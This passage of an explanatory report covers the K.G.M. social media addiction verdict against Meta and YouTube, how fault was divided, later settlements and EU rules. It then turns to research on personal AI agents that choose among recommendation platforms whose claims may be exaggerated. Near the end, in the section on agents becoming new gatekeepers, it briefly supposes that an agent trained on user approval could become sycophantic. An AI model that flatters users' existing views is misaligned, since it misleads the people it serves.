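Meta agreed that K.G.M. had struggled with her mental health but attributed this to other causes. The two companies pointed to her family history, difficulties at home and at school, and learning disabilities. They also argued that she had turned to the apps to cope with her problems, which would mean that her distress had caused the heavy use. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist, Victoria Burke, testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". This supports the claim that the apps contributed to K.G.M.'s problems but does not show that they were the main cause.

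YouTube relied more on how little she had used the relevant parts of its service. It said that it was more like television than social media, and that her use had declined as she got older. By its figures, she had averaged one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since the feed launched in 2020. That is a strong argument about Shorts but a much weaker one about autoplay, and it doesn't cover the several years she had used YouTube before 2020.

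After the verdict, a Meta spokesperson told CBS News that teen mental health "is profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". All four companies could say the same, and if that were a complete defence, none of them would be liable for harm they had caused together. But a negligent company can be liable without being the sole cause, according to an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026). If Meta means that nobody can measure how much of one teenager's depression came from Instagram, it has a point, but the jury didn't need that measurement to find Meta liable.

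### Two lines on the verdict form

Jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) and to the same seven about YouTube in a second *Verdict Form*. They found that each company's negligence in design or operation was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., as was its failure to warn. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with her, according to her lawyers, cited by MLex. The jury deliberated for nine days and at one point told the judge it was struggling to agree about one of the defendants.

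The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and YouTube owes 30%, or $1.8 million.

The percentages come from a third *Verdict Form*, which covers damages. It has one line for Meta, one for YouTube and a total that must equal 100%. It has no line for TikTok, Snap, a family member or any other cause, so the jury could not record a share for the companies that had settled.

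The verdict form had no lines for TikTok and Snap, and it doesn't show why. Their absence is a little surprising, because Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Kuhl had refused to strike defences that included dividing the fault. California law generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of damages for distress. A defendant can also ask the jury to assign a percentage to a party that settled or was never sued, if the defendant can prove that party's fault.

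Many different views of the case would produce the same two numbers. The rows below are invented divisions of the full responsibility, in percent.

| Meta | YouTube | TikTok | Snap | Other people | On a form with two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 / 30 |
| 35 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 70 / 30 |
| 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 70 / 30 |

If the last row were right and the $3 million covered all of K.G.M.'s harm, Meta's 14% would come to $420,000 in compensation instead of $2.1 million. But jurors had to set the total before they divided it, and it isn't clear from their answers whether they had already left out harm that they blamed on others.

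### What the 70% can mean about causes

The jurors assigned percentages of "responsibility", which can include blame as well as causation. They might have given Meta a larger share because they thought Instagram had done more harm, or because Meta's managers had, in their view, behaved worse. A learning disability could be a major cause of someone's distress and still have no share of the responsibility, because nobody is at fault for it.

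Even if the jurors had tried to divide only the causal effect, the 70/30 split would be consistent with very different facts. In this invented table, harm is on a scale from 0 to 100, and each row gives Shapley values of 70 for Instagram and 30 for YouTube.

| Harm from Instagram alone | Harm from YouTube alone | Harm from both | Harm prevented by removing YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
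| 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

Removing YouTube would prevent most of the harm in the second row, even though YouTube is harmless alone, and none of it in the third, where YouTube alone is quite harmful. The 30% matches the benefit of fixing YouTube only in the first row. All three rows also leave out TikTok and Snapchat, which K.G.M. would presumably have kept using if either defendant had changed its design.

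### The June ruling and the appeal

Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She found "substantial evidence" that design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, regardless of the content, according to passages of the 26-page ruling quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta had argued that the addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to Hollingsworth LLP.

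In a ruling of this kind, the court decides whether the jury had enough evidence for its findings. The court does not independently estimate what caused the harm, and its ruling does not make the 70/30 split more precise.

Meta has since appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July. Google has said it will appeal too. According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the companies are likely to rely on Section 230 and may also challenge the evidence that their designs were a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. If they win on Section 230, a higher court could overturn the verdict without deciding whether the apps harmed her.

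### Later cases, and a settlement that depends on rivals

By early November 2026, no other case in the Los Angeles series had produced a verdict. One case was due for trial in August, but Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a plaintiff known as R.K.C., who then dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). The next trial combined the claims of S.J. and K.D.B., both teenagers. TikTok and YouTube settled with both, and Meta settled with S.J. shortly before jury selection. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reported that Meta then settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, leaving only Snap. Snap announced settlements with both plaintiffs on 2 November, ending the trial during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm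 Trial* reported.

A form like the one in K.G.M.'s case could make it risky to be the last defendant. Suppose four companies are equally responsible and three settle. If the form lists only the fourth company, that company's share rises from 25% to 100% unless it persuades the court to add the others. This risk may have influenced Snap's decision to settle, but Snap had other reasons to avoid a trial. *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* (Bell, 2026) reports that Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify.

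About 9,800 personal injury cases against the four companies are pending in state and federal courts, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Governments have also sued. A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harms to children, and the penalties in that case have reached $942 million. On 26 August, Meta settled with most other states. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the sum at $17.1 billion, while other reports give about $18 billion.

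Unlike the verdict, the states' settlement with Meta depends partly on what other platforms do. Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers, but Morris reports that it will not pay $5.3 billion of the total unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements with the states. The Straits Times reports that part of the deal depends on those two companies making similar product changes, such as daily screen-time limits. A firm that restrains itself alone can lose users' time to rivals, as in Ichihashi and Kim's half-hour example, and matching limits would reduce that loss. The condition also gives the states a strong financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube.

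### The European duty on each service

The European Union can act on addictive design without an injured plaintiff. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes EU efforts to regulate recommenders and addictive features as part of a wider international push to protect minors. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of its own service every year, including risks from its design and algorithms. Serious harm to people's mental well-being is one of the systemic risks it must assess. The platform must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it doesn't.

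The duty concerns risks to users in general, so nobody has to decide whether Instagram or a difficult childhood caused one girl's depression. But each company assesses only its own service, using its own logs. Every company could report a modest risk while the total was severe, as with the five recommenders that each stayed within a monthly limit. The Act lets the Commission invite several platforms to draw up a joint code of conduct when they share a significant risk, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the combined effect.

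The Commission has also investigated each company separately. It opened proceedings that covered addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram, that May. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act, which TikTok could contest. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. It could therefore consider the recommendations, which the Los Angeles jurors had to leave aside.

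The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok can measure that time from its own logs, but it can't tell from them whether a teenager who closes the app at midnight goes to sleep or opens YouTube.

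## Software agents that choose among platforms for the user

TikTok can't track whether a teenager opens YouTube after closing its app, but software on the teenager's side could. Several researchers propose a user agent, a program that works for one person, collects recommendations from several platforms and decides which to show her. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) describes an agent that would have her history on every service, which no single platform has, but no access to the patterns the platforms learn from millions of other people.

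### Why choosing a platform may not be enough

People may not get the best service simply by leaving bad platforms, so an agent could still help them. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) shows why, using a model in which two platforms each try to attract as many of N users as possible. Each platform commits to a bandit algorithm, and each user then joins one platform and stays there. Let R_A(n) be the total enjoyment a user can expect from algorithm A when n people use it. R_A(n) normally rises with n, because the algorithm learns from all of them.

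The paper's measure of success is the user quality level, which is the enjoyment of the worst-off user once nobody wants to switch platforms. If users could settle in several ways, the level is the lowest that any of them produces. With only one user, competition works perfectly, because a platform that offers her anything less than the best available algorithm loses her to a rival that offers it.

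When there are many users and each platform has its own data, a platform can make up for a poor algorithm with a large audience. The numbers here are invented.

| | Enjoyment with 1 user | Enjoyment with 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm | 60 | 90 |
| Poor algorithm | 40 | 65 |

Suppose all 100 people use a platform with the poor algorithm. Anyone who moves alone to a rival with the good one sees their quality level drop from 65 to 60, so nobody moves, although everyone would get 90 if they all moved together. The platform keeps its audience as long as it gives them at least 60. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the user quality level can settle anywhere between the best a lone user could get (60 here) and the best all users could get together (90). A platform that opens shortly before its rival can lock in the lowest level.

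Some policy reports propose making platforms share their data. A user who switched platforms would then still benefit from what the algorithms had learned from everyone else, so a platform with a poor algorithm could no longer keep its users just by having a large audience. But sharing can also discourage platforms from exploring. Suppose there are 100 users, and trying an unfamiliar item on one of them lowers her payoff by 1 but produces information worth 0.05 to every user. If the platforms do this once with everyone, each user gains 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4. A user who moves to a platform that doesn't experiment on her gains 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 from the other users' data. A platform that explores as much as would be best for everyone therefore loses users to one that explores less.

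Jagadeesan and colleagues solve one case in which users care as much about later enjoyment as about present enjoyment. In that case, when both platforms use the same algorithm, shared data lead to a single quality level strictly between the two extremes, so sharing prevents both the worst outcome and the best.

All users in this model have the same fixed tastes, and each can use only one platform and cannot switch later. A software agent that consulted every platform at each request would remove the one-platform restriction.

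### When every platform exaggerates

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* models such an agent. When a user makes a request, each platform's own software agent offers one item from its catalogue. The item has a true value to her, r, between 0 and 1, which her agent learns only after she consumes it. The platform reports a value of

A = r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is its level of exaggeration. An honest platform sets λ to 0, and one with λ = 1 claims that every item is perfect. The user agent subtracts a correction for that platform's past exaggeration, which gives the item's score, and chooses each item with probability proportional to e^(score/ν). The smaller ν is, the more reliably it picks the highest score. A platform earns the true value of whatever users consume from it.

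The paper compares the result with what the user would have got by staying on her original platform:

change in welfare = gain from wider choice − loss from distorted reports.

The gain is how much more value she would get from an agent that knew every item's true value than from her original platform. The loss is the difference between the value she would get from that agent and the value she gets from the real one.

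Suppose the user's original platform always offers items worth 0.7, two others offer items worth 0.9 and 0.2, and ν is 0.1. An agent given the true values would pick the best item 88% of the time and get her 0.876 on average, a gain of 0.176 over her original platform. If all three platforms claim a value of 1 and the agent relies on those claims, it chooses at random and she averages 0.6. This is a loss of 0.276 compared with using the true values, and it leaves her 0.1 worse off than if she had access only to her original platform.

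The best platform can't fix this by being honest. If it reported 0.9 while the others claimed 1, its chance of being chosen would fall from 33% to 16%. The paper proves that maximal exaggeration by every platform is a Nash equilibrium when the agent doesn't assess credibility. The equilibrium is weak, meaning no platform can gain by departing from it, but one might do equally well. The proof doesn't show that platforms would end up there.

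### Checking claims after consumption

The proposed agent remembers how much each platform overstated its items. After each purchase or viewing, it moves that platform's correction a fraction η of the way towards the latest gap between the claim and the true value. With η = 1, trying each of the three platforms once gives corrections of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. Subtracting these from the platforms' claims of 1 gives the true values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, so the platforms can keep exaggerating without misleading the agent.

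The user pays for this by consuming some bad items. In the example, calculating her expected average from the model's rules puts her behind her original platform over the first four requests and ahead of it from the fifth. The paper's general guarantee is more cautious:

change in welfare ≥ gain − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν).

Here n is the number of platforms, T is the number of requests and Ψ is the loss from checking one platform, which is about 1 in the example. δ is the most that the gap between a platform's claims and the true values can vary for any user. With δ = 0, the formula guarantees that she does at least as well as before only from the 18th request onward. If δ is above about 0.035, it guarantees nothing. A platform that always claims 1 but offers items of uneven quality could easily push δ above that, because its overstatement varies from item to item.

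Each additional platform needs its own check, and a user can check only one item per request. For example, a user might have 20 platforms available: her original one, whose items are always worth 0.5, a perfect one, and 18 whose items are worth 0. All 20 claim that their items are worth 1. Over her first ten requests, she averages at most 0.15, even though a perfect item is available each time. Other users' checks don't speed this up because each agent keeps its own records.

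The paper also reports simulations with 128 users, 16 platforms and 4,096 rounds of requests. One market was synthetic, and the other divided real Amazon musical instruments among invented platforms. The table gives the average change in value compared with staying on the original platform.

| Market | Platforms' behaviour | Agent believes all claims | Agent assesses credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
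| Synthetic | Learn how much to exaggerate | −0.039 | +0.048 |
| Synthetic | Always claim the maximum | −0.062 | +0.030 |
| Amazon | Learn how much to exaggerate | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| Amazon | Always claim the maximum | −0.016 | −0.009 |

Assessing credibility helped in every case, but in the Amazon market it didn't clearly make users better off than staying on the same platform. When platforms learned how much to exaggerate, about two thirds of the Amazon users and one third of the synthetic ones ended up worse off. The Amazon platforms offered more similar items, so users gained less from a wider choice, and the randomness in the agent's choices hurt them more than it helped.

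The Amazon figures also depend on the paper's measure of value, which is how similar the text describing a product is to the text describing the user's past purchases. Where actual ratings were available, this measure was weakly or even negatively related to them. The average user did gain under a measure based on ratings.

### Why honest platforms could still change tastes

This model assumes that each user's interests stay fixed, so its results don't show that an agent would protect users from preference shifts. The agent might even reward platforms that cause them. Suppose a platform turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, then offers him conspiracy videos that he enjoys as much as it promised. The agent would find no exaggeration, give the platform a good record and choose it more often.

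To detect the shift, the agent would have to compare Bob's current tastes with a baseline, and choosing one would be as hard as it was for the five recommenders. His history across all his services would help, because it would include the influence of every feed.

### A simulated market of language models

An overlapping team at Tsinghua University and Tencent examined exaggeration in actual sales language. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to play the shoppers, their agents and the platforms. They took purchase histories from Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods, and set aside the last item each reviewer had rated at least four stars. A model then wrote a shopping request that the item would suit, without identifying it. Six platforms each proposed one item with a short sales pitch, the agent chose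 three for a ranked shortlist, and the simulated shopper bought one or declined.

The agent received the target in nearly nine tenths of cases, compared with about one fifth when the shopper entered a single platform at random. The setup makes most of this difference inevitable. The team had every platform that stocked the target propose it at least 80% of the time. Their formula uses that rule and the way they divided the stock to predict rates of 86.8% with the agent and 20% with a random platform. Real shoppers also don't choose platforms at random, so the benefit would be smaller for someone who already knows where to buy guitar strings.

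When the team divided the same stock among 24 platforms instead of six, the target item reached the agent 8 percentage points more often, but shoppers bought it 13 points less often because it faced more rivals for the three places on the agent's shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one item to six put the target on it 38 points more often but raised purchases by only 2 points.

To test exaggeration, Hong and colleagues instructed a third of the platforms to write confident, one-sided pitches without inventing facts. Another third gave a balanced account, and the rest stressed evidence and limitations. The one-sided platforms won 73% to 78% of first places on the shortlist. The team then let each agent keep a record of whether a platform's earlier claims had matched the shopper's simulated review. The one-sided platforms' share fell to 36% to 41%, close to their third of the market,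 and purchases of the target rose by 5.8 points.

These records measure how accurately a platform describes a product, rather than how satisfied the shopper is with it. In one case, a platform warned that a speaker was meant for a bass and might not sound right with a guitar. The shopper returned it for that reason, but the agent still recorded the platform as reliable. An ordinary star rating would have lowered the platform's score despite its honest warning.

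The agents learned faster when all the shoppers' records were pooled. Over the first 50 rounds, the one-sided platforms won 39% of first places with pooled records and 57% with separate ones, but the difference had almost disappeared by round 200. In this market, sharing data helps newcomers avoid checking every platform themselves. It doesn't cause the free-riding in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, because these agents don't choose how much to explore.

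However, the platforms kept the same style throughout, so they couldn't build a good record and then exploit it. The shoppers were also language models, whose reactions to a sales pitch are weak evidence of how people would react.

### The case that agents restore control

A user agent would let someone say what she wants before any platform chooses what to show her, whereas the browser extensions in the field experiments mostly rearranged posts the platforms had already selected. An agent could also make individual controls work across services. If it handled all four of the chess viewer's apps, it could mute chess on every one and track her total exposure.

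The popularity of ad blockers suggests that such tools can spread widely. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate that Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. Volunteers maintained the main list of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy and change it. User control doesn't have to mean a worse product, since the independent blocker uBlock Origin on Firefox still removes far more advertising than the filter built into Google's Chrome.

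A company that sells an agent could also have better incentives than the platforms whose feeds the agent manages. If the company earned a subscription for as long as a user kept the agent, it would bear the whole loss if she left, like the joint owner in the shared-cost example, so it might want to restrain all four feeds. This argument fails if the platforms pay the company for each user it sends them.

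Platforms may refuse to deal with agents at all. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats an agent inside a user's account as the user's representative, not as an outside business seeking access to the platform. The question is then whether users may choose how to exercise rights they already have. The paper points out that a blanket ban on agents users have authorized may protect the platform from a new intermediary acting on users' behalf.

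### The case that agents become new gatekeepers

Both market models assume that the agent has no interests of its own. A real agent would come from a company, and its choices would decide which platforms got attention. Those choices can also depend heavily on the language model the agent uses. When Hong and colleagues tested language models on the sports requests, without any records of past claims, the one-sided platforms won 46% of first places with GLM-5.2 and 78% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most users would never know that a change of model had redirected their attention. An agent trained on users' approval might also be sycophantic and pick platforms that confirmed what users already thought.

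Gamba and colleagues give several precedents for software that began by serving users and later served others as well. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus started letting through advertisements that met its criteria, and it charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Automated investment advisers promised neutral advice, but many earn money from affiliated funds. Their default settings also strongly influenced investors. On one platform, those who had previously held only shares tended to stay at the default of 50% shares. An agent's provider could likewise charge platforms for a place on the shortlist, or favour its own services by default.

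Users may also get better results while losing the ability to challenge how the system works. Volunteers once ran public blocklists for spam, and senders could argue about why they were listed. Large email providers replaced these with private classifiers that filter spam much better but don't explain their decisions. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that this history doesn't show whether the improvement required the loss of public control.

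They identify three conditions that let people organize a challenge. Outsiders must be able to observe what the software does, the software must run on infrastructure that the dominant firms don't control, and the body that sets the rules must offer a formal way to contest them. Ad blockers on Chrome lost much of their independence from Google when it replaced the interface they relied on with a more restrictive one. Google cited security and speed, but it also sells advertisements that the extensions block.

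Many of the rules for AI agents are in the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 as a standard for connecting agents to outside services. It has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025. Anyone can read the standard, propose changes and run their own software with it. But companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Anthropic control the foundation's budget and membership rules, and user groups have no formal standing. Google also owns YouTube, one of the recommenders that an agent might need to restrain. Most people use agents that a provider hosts, and the provider decides which services those agents may reach.

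Gamba and colleagues propose that outside parties be able to audit what agents do, that self-run agents remain a practical alternative, and that providers owe users a duty like the one financial advisers owe their clients. They also want user representatives to be able to challenge the standard. Their forecast rests on analogies with four older technologies, mostly in the United States and Europe, so it supports adopting such safeguards early but does not prove that agents will develop as those technologies did.

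Competition among agents may not be enough to discipline them. An agent with years of a user's history and a record of every platform's exaggerations could serve her better than a rival with a better algorithm but no records. She would then have the same reason to stay as someone who keeps using a platform with a poor algorithm because it has their data. Letting her transfer those records to another agent would make it easier to leave, provided the new agent could read them.
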